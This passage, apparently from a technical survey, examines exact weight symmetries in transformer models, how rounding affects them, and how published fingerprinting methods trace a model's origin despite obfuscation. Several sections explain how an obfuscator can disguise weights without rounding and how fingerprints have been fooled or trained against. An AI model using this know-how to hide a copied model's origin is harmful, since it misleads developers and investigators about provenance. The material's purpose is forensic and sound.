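The last two rows are controls. GPT-2's LayerNorm allows reorderings but not independent sign changes, as the theory predicts. In the other control, Sweeney added biases to the two writing matrices in TinyLlama's first layer, then changed everything except those biases. The logits stayed the same only when the biases were changed too. The permitted and forbidden results differ by a factor of nearly a million for GPT-2's signs, so there is little doubt about which changes belong in which group.

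Sweeney also checked whether a fine-tuning update still works after the change of coordinates. With an adapter (a small trained addition to the weights), Qwen2.5-1.5B had an accuracy of 94.5% on a sentiment task. After Sweeney changed the base model's coordinates and transformed the adapter in the same way, accuracy was 94.4%, a difference of one example out of 872. When the adapter was transformed with the right reordering but without the right signs, accuracy fell to 52.3%, about the same as with no adapter.

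In Sweeney's test, reordering BERT's feed-forward neurons changed the layer's output by about 0.00003. *SELF* (2025), a paper on identifying models from their weights, applied random invertible matrices to the queries and keys in the first eight layers of OPT-1.3B. This changed the weights substantially but barely changed the logits. OPT adds learned position vectors to its input, so any invertible matrix is allowed for its queries and keys.

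These tests provide little evidence about rotary embeddings. GPT-2 and OPT don't use them, and Sweeney's changes cancel inside the reading matrices, before the model computes any query or key. The rotary part of the census therefore rests mainly on the derivation and the completeness theorem. A direct test would apply a random commutant matrix to every head of a model like Llama 3 and compare the result with that of an unequal scaling of the same planes, using prompts long enough for the slow planes to rotate noticeably.

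### What exact means in floating point

The definition of an exact weight symmetry assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, while a bfloat16 number has only 8. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) gives the largest relative rounding error as about 0.39% for bfloat16 and 0.049% for float16, the other common 16-bit format. A weight change that is exact on paper can therefore alter the outputs slightly, because the new weights are rounded when stored or because the rounding changes while the model runs.

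Sign flips do neither. Flipping a stream coordinate negates one entry of the stream and the matching column of each reading matrix. The two sign changes cancel in every product, so every sum and every rounding step stays the same.

Scaling by a power of two is just as safe, since it changes a number's exponent but not its digits. If an obfuscator multiplies a neuron's up row by 8 and divides its down column by 8, the up value and its product with the gate become exactly 8 times larger, and the down column cancels the factor exactly. The output is the same bit for bit, unless some number becomes too large or too small for the format. A factor of 3 generally changes the digits, so most of the scaled weights need rounding.

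Koike-Akino separates changes that are exact in theory from those that remain exact in a stored model. The strictest test accepts a change only if the error on sampled outputs is zero. On SmolLM2-135M, a search over neuron reorderings, power-of-two scalings and value-output changes found a version of the whole model that passed this test and compressed slightly better than the original. Looser tests allow an error below a stated threshold or measure the effect on real text.

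Reorderings leave every stored number intact, but they change the order in which the model adds terms, which can change the result in floating point. For example, bfloat16 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, so adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because each 1 is lost to rounding. Adding 1 + 1 + 256 gives 258. Hardware usually keeps running totals in 32 bits and rounds only the result, which makes these errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

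Dense rotations cause the largest rounding error in the weights. Each new weight is a sum of many old weights multiplied by entries of the rotation matrix, so bfloat16 can almost never store it exactly. If the weights are normally distributed, rounding adds an error of about 0.17% of the weight matrix's norm.

| Change | Rounding of stored weights | Effect while the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flips and powers of two | None | None, unless a number leaves the format's range |
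| Reorderings | None | Different order of addition |
| Other scalings | Most scaled weights | Slightly different products and sums |
| Dense rotations and general invertible matrices | Nearly every weight | All intermediate values change |

Some powerful ways to disguise the weights require no rounding. Rotating every rotary plane by 90 degrees makes W_Q look unrelated to the original, but it only swaps rows and changes signs, so the magnitudes of the entries stay exactly the same. For the value and output weights, an obfuscator can combine reordering, sign changes and scaling by powers of two, also without rounding.

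### Reorderings in bfloat16

Wood and Stringer measured how much reordering affects these models in bfloat16, the precision in which people usually run them. They compared each original model with five randomly reordered copies on 500 sentences from WikiText-2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the table measures how much the predicted next-token distribution changed, with zero meaning no change. For each model, the first two results are averages over the five copies, and the last is the worst of the five.

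| Model | Divergence | Same most likely token | Largest logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat | 0.0006 | 98.75% | 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.0018 | 98.67% | 5.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0029 | 97.06% | 4.5 |

Wood and Stringer's largest logit difference, 5.8, is far above Sweeney's 0.0001, but it is the maximum of at least ten million differences, because they recorded 1,000 logits at every position. The tiny divergences show that such large differences mostly affect tokens that the model is very unlikely to output. For TinyLlama, even the worst of the five copies was closer to the original than any of the three quantised versions Wood and Stringer tested, including two that store weights in 8 bits. They also report that the differences disappear as the precision of the calculation rises, which is strong evidence that rounding causes them.

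Both studies tested TinyLlama, so their results can be roughly compared. Reordering only its stream changed the largest logit by about 1.4 in bfloat16 and by 0.00009 in Sweeney's 32-bit test, about 16,000 times less. Rounding errors are 65,536 times smaller in 32 bits than in bfloat16. The two factors are of a similar order, though they shouldn't be expected to match exactly because the prompts and the number of recorded logits differ.

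Small errors can change the text a model writes, because one different token affects every token after it. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* studied unmodified models that always choose the most likely token, and found that running TinyLlama in one 16-bit format rather than the other typically shifts its logits by about 0.026. Whether the outputs diverge depends on how close the logits of the top two tokens were, and hardly at all on the size of the error. So a disguised model that occasionally answers differently from its source at 16-bit precision may still be mathematically equivalent to it.

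A bfloat16 test of a proposed symmetry would reject a plain reordering if the tolerance were 0.0001, and might accept a forbidden change in a slow rotary plane if the tolerance were 5. Running the same comparison in both bfloat16 and 32-bit precision is better. The error from a true symmetry should shrink by several orders of magnitude at 32 bits, whereas the error from a forbidden change will stop shrinking once rounding error is smaller than the effect of the change itself.

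### Rotations in bfloat16

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct measurements of stored rotations. Its goal is to let many participants run one large model together without any of them being able to assemble a full copy. Each participant holds a few layers, and the system repeatedly multiplies the weights on either side of each boundary by a random orthogonal matrix and its inverse, so that pieces collected at different times no longer fit together.

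They applied up to 10,000 such steps to Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. With 32-bit weights, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. With float16 or bfloat16 weights, the errors accumulated until the model became unusable. This is roughly what one would expect if each step adds an independent error of 0.17%, because 10,000 steps would then add about 100 times as much, or 17% of the weights' norm. The same calculation for 32-bit weights gives less than 0.0003%.

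An obfuscator needs to rotate only once, and a second version of the experiment comes close to testing a single rotation. Long and colleagues kept a high-precision copy of the weights, applied every rotation to that copy, and rounded the result to 16 bits only to run the model. Since a product of rotations is a rotation, the 16-bit model at any step is the original with one combined rotation applied and then rounded once. Its perplexity stayed stable over all 10,000 steps at every precision. If anything, the test is harsher than an ordinary rotation of the stream, because their scheme gives each boundary its own rotation, so it needs extra matrices on the skip connections, and these must be rounded too.

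Quantisation results also support this. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos and colleagues fold the rotation into the weights at full precision and state that this leaves the output unchanged "assuming sufficient precision". They then round weights, activations and stored keys and values to 8 bits. The perplexity of Llama 2 7B rises from 5.47 to 5.50, and that of Llama 2 70B from 3.32 to 3.33. These increases include the effect of quantising everything to 8-bit integers, so rounding only the rotated weights to bfloat16 should raise perplexity even less.

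Invertible matrices that aren't orthogonal can magnify rounding error. If an obfuscator replaces W_V with S W_V and stores it in bfloat16, the rounding error passes through S⁻¹ in the output matrix. This can magnify it by up to the condition number of S, the ratio between the most and the least that S stretches any direction. A random 128 × 128 matrix typically has a condition number in the hundreds, so an error of 0.17% can become serious in the worst case. This is presumably why *SELF* added a multiple of the identity to its random query-key matrices before inverting them. Long and colleagues also use only matrices with condition numbers near 1. The 4,194,304 value-output parameters of Llama 3 8B are all free in exact arithmetic, but anyone who stores the result in 16 bits has to avoid nearly singular choices of S.

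## What do the surviving symmetries mean for hiding or tracing a model's origin?

For each free parameter an architecture removes from the symmetries available to an obfuscator, an investigator gains one more number to compare. For example, if the gains are already absorbed and the residual stream can rotate freely, the inner products among the rows of an attention head's W_Q and W_K capture everything about those weights that survives the rotation. With d_h = 128, there are 256 rows and therefore 256 × 257/2 = 32,896 inner products.

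Without a rotary embedding, the invertible matrix between queries and keys accounts for 16,384 of these, leaving 16,512 independent invariants. With a rotary embedding, the commutant accounts for only 128, leaving 32,768. The difference, 16,256, is the number of free parameters that the rotary embedding removes from that matrix.

### Norms that rotary embeddings fix

Let Q_j and K_j again be the two rows of W_Q and of W_K in rotary plane j, now with the gains absorbed, and let ‖·‖ be the square root of the sum of squared entries. In each plane, a commutant matrix multiplies Q_j by a rotation and a positive factor s, while its inverse transpose multiplies K_j by the same rotation and 1/s. So ‖Q_j‖ becomes s‖Q_j‖, ‖K_j‖ becomes ‖K_j‖/s, and the product ‖Q_j‖‖K_j‖ stays the same. Rotating the residual stream multiplies Q_j and K_j on the right by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves their norms.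 Reordering heads moves each head's 64 products together.

Without a rotary embedding, attention scores depend on the query and key weights only through the combined matrix W_QᵀW_K. If the residual stream can also be rotated, only quantities such as that matrix's singular values stay fixed. The table shows the difference for a head with one plane, query rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and key rows (1, 0) and (0, 2). The stream rotation has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

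| Change | Query norm | Key norm | Product of norms | W_QᵀW_K, row by row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 2.24 | 7.07 | (3, 0), (0, 2) |
| Quarter turn, doubled | 6.32 | 1.12 | 7.07 | (3, 0), (0, 2) |
| Rotation of the stream | 3.16 | 2.24 | 7.07 | (2.36, 0.48), (0.48, 2.64) |
| Unequal scaling: (2, 0), (0, 1) | 6.08 | 2.06 | 12.54 | (3, 0), (0, 2) |

The unequal scaling is exact only without a rotary embedding, and it is the only change that alters the product of norms. The singular values of W_QᵀW_K are 3 and 2 in every row, so a fingerprint based on them alone is the same for the last change as for the others.

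Each plane has its own fixed frequency, so plane 17 of one model corresponds to plane 17 of another, and only the heads need matching. Each plane also gives more invariants than a single product. Its four rows have ten inner products and the commutant has two parameters, which leaves eight invariants. These include the ratio of the two singular values of Q_j and the same ratio for K_j.

An investigator must first absorb the gains, because their stored values are arbitrary. In a LayerNorm model, the investigator should then subtract the mean from each row of a reading matrix, because LayerNorm's own mean subtraction makes those row means arbitrary.

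If two models share a vocabulary, token embeddings remove the unknown stream rotation. For the embeddings e_s and e_t of two tokens, the product e_sᵀ Q_jᵀ K_j e_t gives one number per plane. The rotation cancels between each embedding and the rows next to it, and the commutant matrix cancels between Q_jᵀ and K_j. Comparing these numbers across models requires matching only the order of the heads. Rescaling the whole stream is a nearly exact symmetry that multiplies all the numbers by a common factor, so comparing their ratios is safer.

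### Norms that gated layers fix

After gain absorption, no weight change that exactly preserves the model's outputs can alter the length of a SwiGLU neuron's gate row g_j, and reordering the neurons only reorders the lengths. In an ungated ReLU layer, such changes can alter the lengths of the input row w_j and the output column a_j, as long as the product of the two lengths stays fixed.

| Part of the model | Permitted change inside it | What stays fixed, with gains absorbed |
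|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys, no rotary embedding | Any invertible matrix | Singular values of W_QᵀW_K |
| Queries and keys, rotary | Scaled rotation in each plane | ‖Q_j‖‖K_j‖ in each plane |
| Queries and keys, rotary with query-key normalisation | Overall scale, signs and quarter turns | Each plane's share of ‖W_Q‖² and of ‖W_K‖² |
| ReLU, ungated | Positive factor on w_j | ‖w_j‖‖a_j‖ |
| GELU, ungated | None | ‖w_j‖ and ‖a_j‖ separately |
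| SwiGLU or GeGLU | Nonzero factor on u_j | ‖g_j‖, and ‖u_j‖‖a_j‖ |
| ReGLU | Factors on g_j and u_j | ‖g_j‖‖u_j‖‖a_j‖ |

Rescaling the whole stream multiplies all the output columns by the same factor, so entries with a_j are fixed only up to that factor. This rescaling doesn't change the gate norms.

Llama 3 8B has 458,752 gate norms, but comparing them with another model's by cosine similarity would be as misleading as the 96.8% figure in the Upstage dispute. Sorting both lists first makes the comparison more misleading, because sorted samples from similar distributions nearly coincide. The norms are much more useful for pairing neurons across the two models. An investigator can then check the pairing against evidence that wasn't used to make it.

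In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues use a similar idea to build a test for gated layers. They match the hidden neurons of two models first by gate activations and then by up activations, and measure how well the two matchings agree. If one model derives from the other, the matchings should agree, because a neuron's gate and up rows can only be reordered together. This rule is exact for the Llama-style models the test targets. If the models were trained independently, there is no reason for the matchings to agree. The test doesn't give an exact p-value, although its output behaved like one in their experiments. It could also show which parts of Llama 3.1 8B went into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

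### Were the published tests exact?

Several fingerprinting papers report that their scores survive function-preserving changes. This result is informative only if the changes actually preserved the tested model's function.

*SELF* takes the 256 largest singular values of W_QᵀW_K and the 256 largest eigenvalues of W_QW_Kᵀ from each of the first eight layers. It normalises them and adds up the differences between two models, and a total distance below 24 counts as a match. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares the singular values of W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V across all layers. The main version of its fingerprint, GhostSpec, gives a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.85 counts as a match.

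Other fingerprints use hidden states, the vectors that a model produces while it reads a text. REEF, by Zhang and colleagues, feeds 200 texts to both models and uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure, to compare their hidden states at layer 18. TrFP, from *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, records how far each layer moves the residual stream relative to the stream's length, how this relative movement changes between layers, and how far the stream has moved from its starting point.

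| Fingerprint | Model | Change | Exact for that model? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | OPT-1.3B | Reordered stream | Yes | Distance 0.0049 |
| SELF | OPT-1.3B | Invertible matrices on queries and keys, eight layers | Yes, but not for a rotary model | Distance 0.0259 |
| GhostSpec | Llama-2-7B | Scaling; permutation | Apparently | 0.9761 for both |
| REEF | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-7B | Reordering; scaling by 0.8 | Doubtful | 1.0000 for all |
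| TrFP | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Reordered neurons, attention and stream together | Apparently | 0.997 for both |

#### SELF on a model without rotary embeddings

The tests in *SELF* are the easiest to check, because they include the logits. On ten random tokens, the largest change in any logit was 0.00008 after the reordering and 0.00026 after applying the invertible matrices.

The same invertible matrices would break Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the paper's main subjects, because these models use rotary embeddings, which OPT lacks. The fingerprint is still valid for them because no invertible matrix can change it, and every commutant matrix is invertible. However, it discards all the plane-by-plane evidence that the rotary embedding protects.

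The proof covers reorderings of the residual stream but not rotations. Absorbing the normalization gains into the weights before computing the singular values and eigenvalues would extend both the proof and GhostSpec to rotations.

#### GhostSpec and the missing rotation

Wang and colleagues describe their change to the queries and keys as compatible with RoPE. They multiply W_Q by a "doubly block-diagonal" matrix P and W_K by its inverse transpose, then show that the product of queries and keys is unchanged. But their proof includes no rotation, so it covers only the case of offset zero. In that case the product is unchanged for every invertible P, including those that would ruin Llama-2.

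Their change is exact only if each block is a scaled rotation within one plane. They mention random rotation and scaling when describing the experiment, which is consistent with this condition.

Among the other fingerprints in the same experiment, a baseline that compares logits gave the changed models 1.0000, but this is weak evidence because it also gave 0.9967 to the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B. REEF's 1.0000 is better evidence, because even Vicuna, a light fine-tune of Llama 2, scored 0.9992. The hidden states of the changed models must therefore have stayed almost identical, at least on the test texts.

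A GhostSpec score of 0.9761 is the highest possible, because the formula passes the distance between two spectra through a sigmoid, and a distance of zero gives 1 − 1/(1 + e^3.71) ≈ 0.9761. The singular values of the raw matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O scored only 0.2585 on a scaled and permuted Llama-2-7B-chat. Part of the experiment reordered the neurons of the feed-forward layers, which does not test GhostSpec because it uses only attention weights.

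Wang and colleagues also tried a feed-forward fingerprint based on the singular values of the up and down matrices. It separated fine-tuned models from unrelated ones, but up-down scaling changes those singular values. The gate matrix, which they left out, would be a better choice because, after gain absorption, no exact symmetry changes its singular values.

#### Reorderings that may not have preserved the model

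In the reordering test by Zhang and colleagues, a baseline that compares the models' output logits fell to 0.0000 for all three models. An exact reordering leaves every logit unchanged, so a score of zero suggests that something else changed. They describe permuting the columns of both the weight matrices and the hidden states, which may mean that they didn't carry the permutation through the whole network. The scaling test raises a similar doubt. If it multiplied every weight matrix by 0.8, it also multiplied each attention logit by 0.64 and changed the gate values, and neither change is a symmetry of these models.

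REEF's invariance can be shown without the experiment, though. CKA with a linear kernel uses only the inner products between the hidden states of different texts. An orthogonal change to the stream preserves these inner products, so it doesn't affect REEF. The paper's theorem covers only reorderings and uniform scalings.

The later tests in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* are more convincing. They reordered the neurons, attention and residual stream together. REEF scored 0.9998 on both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in bfloat16, so the models were evidently still working, while the cosine similarity of the raw weights fell to 0.09 for Qwen and 0.04 for Llama.

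However, the proof in the same paper has the familiar gap. It reorders the query and key coordinates inside attention and cancels the two permutations, ignoring the rotation between them. In a fully rotary head with distinct frequencies, no reordering of these coordinates other than the identity is exact. An exact one would need 2 × 2 blocks of the form aI + bJ, and the identity is the only such matrix whose entries are all zeros and ones, as a permutation requires. The good scores suggest that the experiment reordered whole heads or value coordinates, which is exact.

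TrFP uses only lengths and distances in the residual stream, so rotations can't affect it either. For a LayerNorm model, both TrFP and REEF would need to subtract the mean from each hidden state. Otherwise, whatever the layers write along the all-ones direction, which is arbitrary in such a model, would add to the measured lengths and inner products.

*FNF* finds groups of stream coordinates that become active together and compares the groups' activity between two models. Llama-2-7B and its chat version score 0.9493, and Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version score 0.9582. Reordering neurons doesn't change which ones respond together, as the paper argues, but RMSNorm models like these also permit sign changes and rotations, which the argument doesn't address. The scores also need a baseline from unrelated models, because each is the largest of 64 × 64 = 4,096 correlations and could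 be high by chance.

### False matches

A fingerprint that never changes is useless if unrelated models share it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* tests this in the largest direct comparison, with 14 source models and 56 candidates from seven families. These form 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a match. PCS is the cosine similarity of the raw weights. ICS compares products of weight matrices and token embeddings that reordering doesn't change.

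| Fingerprint | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs rejected | Mean score, related | Mean score, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 91.7% | 100% | 0.906 | 0.034 |
| ICS | 93.9% | 100% | 0.933 | 0.003 |
| REEF | 100% | 0% | 0.889 | 0.728 |
| TrFP | 100% | 100% | 0.887 | 0.248 |

(The PCS row leaves out seven quantised candidates, which it can't compare.)

REEF wrongly matched every unrelated pair, partly because the usual estimate of CKA is biased upwards when there are few texts and many dimensions. For 200 samples of pure noise in 8,192 dimensions, the usual estimate is 0.976, while an unbiased estimate is 0.001. But in a smaller set of 14 models, using the unbiased estimate only lowered REEF's average score for unrelated models from 0.718 to 0.646. Seven untrained models with random weights averaged 0.46, compared with 0.69 after training, so training itself seems to make hidden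 states more alike.

Other papers disagree about how bad this is. Zhang and colleagues report an average score of 0.24 between Llama-2-7B and unrelated models. *SELF* finds 0.19 to 0.24 on TruthfulQA, the same set of questions, but 0.59 to 0.68 on a set of film reviews. Wang and colleagues find about 0.25 for Llama-2-7B but 0.75 and 0.83 for Mistral-7B against two unrelated models. It isn't clear why the results on TruthfulQA differ so much between papers, though one cause could be that newer models are trained on more similar data. A REEF score means little without scores on the same texts for several models known to be unrelated.

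A dishonest accuser can also choose texts that make unrelated models look similar. *SELF* reports such an attack on HuRef, the earlier method behind PCS and ICS, in which a search over inputs raised the similarity between Llama-2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95% without changing either model. Methods that need inputs should therefore use texts that a neutral party fixes in advance. Invariants computed from the weights alone avoid the problem.

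Weight-based fingerprints have also been tested for false matches. In *SELF*, the closest unrelated model to Llama-2-7B is Mistral-7B-v0.3, at a distance of 34.5. The most distant related model, a version of Llama 2 pruned to 1.3 billion parameters, is at 23.3, just under the threshold of 24 for a match. This threshold classified 99.6% of pairs correctly on a benchmark of 65 models from seven lineages, but *SELF* chose it partly because it did best on that benchmark.

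Wang and colleagues also chose their thresholds on the same 55 pairs they used to rank methods. They then tested 12 new pairs from the Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-32B families and classified all of them correctly. The unrelated MiniMA-3B scored 0.6097 on the simpler version of GhostSpec, just below the threshold of 0.61, although it scored zero on the main version.

They also applied GhostSpec to Pangu Pro MoE, the Huawei model at the centre of the 2025 dispute. Of the models they compared it with, Qwen2.5-14B and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B were the most similar. They call this a potential connection that needs further evidence, which seems right because there is so little data on how often unrelated models of this size and type get similarly high scores.

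Coarser fingerprints hold up better under long fine-tuning. Llemma is Llama-2-7B trained on 700 billion further tokens, and its ICS similarity to the original is only 0.02. Its SELF distance is 12.7, still well inside the threshold, and its main GhostSpec score is 0.953. The training changes the detailed products of weights more than their largest singular values and eigenvalues. Computing both kinds of fingerprint is still useful, since the detailed invariants are harder to match by accident.

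Baseline scores also need care, because papers can report very different values for the same model. For the fine-tuned model WizardMath, Zhang and colleagues report a PCS of 0.025, which *SELF* reuses, while *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* reports 0.9996. A change of vocabulary might explain the gap, because it would shift every later entry if an implementation flattens all the weights into a single list.

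### What ordinary descendants look like

Reordering a model's coordinates removes evidence of its origin, but the reordering can itself suggest obfuscation, because ordinary descendants keep at least 96.2% of stream coordinates in their original slots. Sweeney used these slots to identify the right parent within a family. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B derives from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and its activations matched those of several Qwen models as follows:

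| Compared with | Relationship | Coordinates that match in the same slot |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Parent | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Sibling of the parent | 91.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Separate training run | 0.2% |

A reordered copy would look like the last row if an investigator compared only the same positions in each model. Searching for the best reordering would reveal the difference. Sweeney applied a known random reordering with sign flips to RMSNorm models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and recovered 100% of it from their activations. In tests of this kind, at most 500 tokens of text were enough, and 22 were enough for TinyLlama.

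The search has to allow for sign flips. When a coordinate's sign has flipped, its true partner has the most negative correlation, so a method that looks for the largest positive correlation misses it. On the same activations, such a method recovered only about half of the reordering.

Separately trained models have no such reordering between them. Sweeney fitted the best signed reordering between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 70,000 activation vectors. On new text, it predicted the activations worse than guessing their average (R² = −0.72). Only 15 of 1,536 coordinates kept the same partner and sign across four separate sets of text. So a reordering that covers nearly all coordinates and still works on new text is strong evidence of a shared origin. If it also moves most coordinates to different positions, somebody has probably changed the file on purpose.

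A fitted reordering does not by itself prove that two models share an origin, because the search always returns one. Finding that half of its signs are negative is not evidence either, because 49.7% of the fitted signs were still negative when Sweeney shuffled the activations to destroy any real correspondence.

A deliberate change isn't necessarily dishonest either. Quantisation tools rotate the residual stream, which can also leave the stored normalisation gains at one, and the watermarks of Fernandez and colleagues reorder the stream's dimensions. Honesty depends on whether the developer disclosed the original model.

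### Training after an exact change

Many developers will fine-tune a model after disguising it, and, as Kim explains, an exact change can affect that training. Multiplying one matrix by a factor c and dividing its paired matrix by c has the opposite effect on their gradients. By the chain rule, the first matrix's gradient shrinks by c and the second's grows by c. The steps taken by Adam, the usual optimiser, depend little on the size of the gradients, so both matrices move by the same amount as before. That amount is now too small for the enlarged matrix and too large for the shrunken one.

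A model with two weights, a and b, shows the size of the effect. Its output is ab, which the optimiser tries to reduce. Starting from a = b = 1, one Adam step with a learning rate of 0.001 takes both weights to 0.999 and the output to 0.9980. Starting from a = 10 and b = 0.1, the initial output is the same, but one step takes the weights to 9.999 and 0.099 and the output to 0.9899, a drop about five times as large. In general, starting from a = c and b = 1/c lowers the output further than starting from a = b = 1, by the learning rate times c + 1/c − 2. For c = 1.1 this difference is only about 0.5% of the drop from a = b = 1, so mild rescaling has little effect.

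Kim proves that no standard optimiser avoids this when both versions use the same learning rate. An exact correction for AdamW would multiply each rescaled weight's learning rate by that weight's factor, and divide its weight decay and stabilising constant by the same factor. Perplexity rose by 3.78 points after rescaling, but periodically rebalancing the pairs during training left it within 0.02 of the control.

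Kim shows that each rescaled pair of matrices has exactly one balanced version, in which both have the same norm. An investigator can convert both models to this version before comparing them, which removes the effect of any such rescaling. A thorough comparison would do this separately for each rotary plane and each gated neuron, since each can have its own scaling factor.

Reordering weights and flipping their signs doesn't disturb training with AdamW, at least in exact arithmetic. According to Sweeney, AdamW treats each weight separately, so its updates are reordered and their signs flipped to match. The optimiser's running average of gradients changes in the same way, while its average of squared gradients is only reordered, since squaring removes signs. This argument is algebraic, and no training run tests it. A dense rotation does change the path of training somewhat, because the average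 of squared gradients for a mixed coordinate depends on products of old gradients that AdamW doesn't store. Neither paper measures how much this matters.

Further training makes a reordering harder to recover. Sweeney applied known signed reorderings to copies of two models, trained each copy for 1,500 steps, and then matched pairs of trained copies directly. On average, the match recovered 60.3% of coordinates for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 70.3% for Llama-3.2-1B, but results varied widely between pairs. The original reordering still described every slot correctly, so the coordinates had not moved. Even 60% is far above chance, which is about one coordinate in 1,536. An investigator with checkpoints from early in the further training could do better, because matching at the start recovered every coordinate.

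Training can also target a fingerprint directly, though the limited published evidence favours the investigator. *SELF* fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to increase its distance from the original, but the distance stayed below 17 even after the model's language ability had badly deteriorated. In a similar experiment on TrFP, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* pushed the similarity close to −1 on the training texts, but it stayed above the threshold of 0.5 on the owner's private texts. Both experiments come from the papers that propose the fingerprints, and each tried only a few training objectives, so a more determined attempt might do better. The second result is still a good reason to keep the test texts private.
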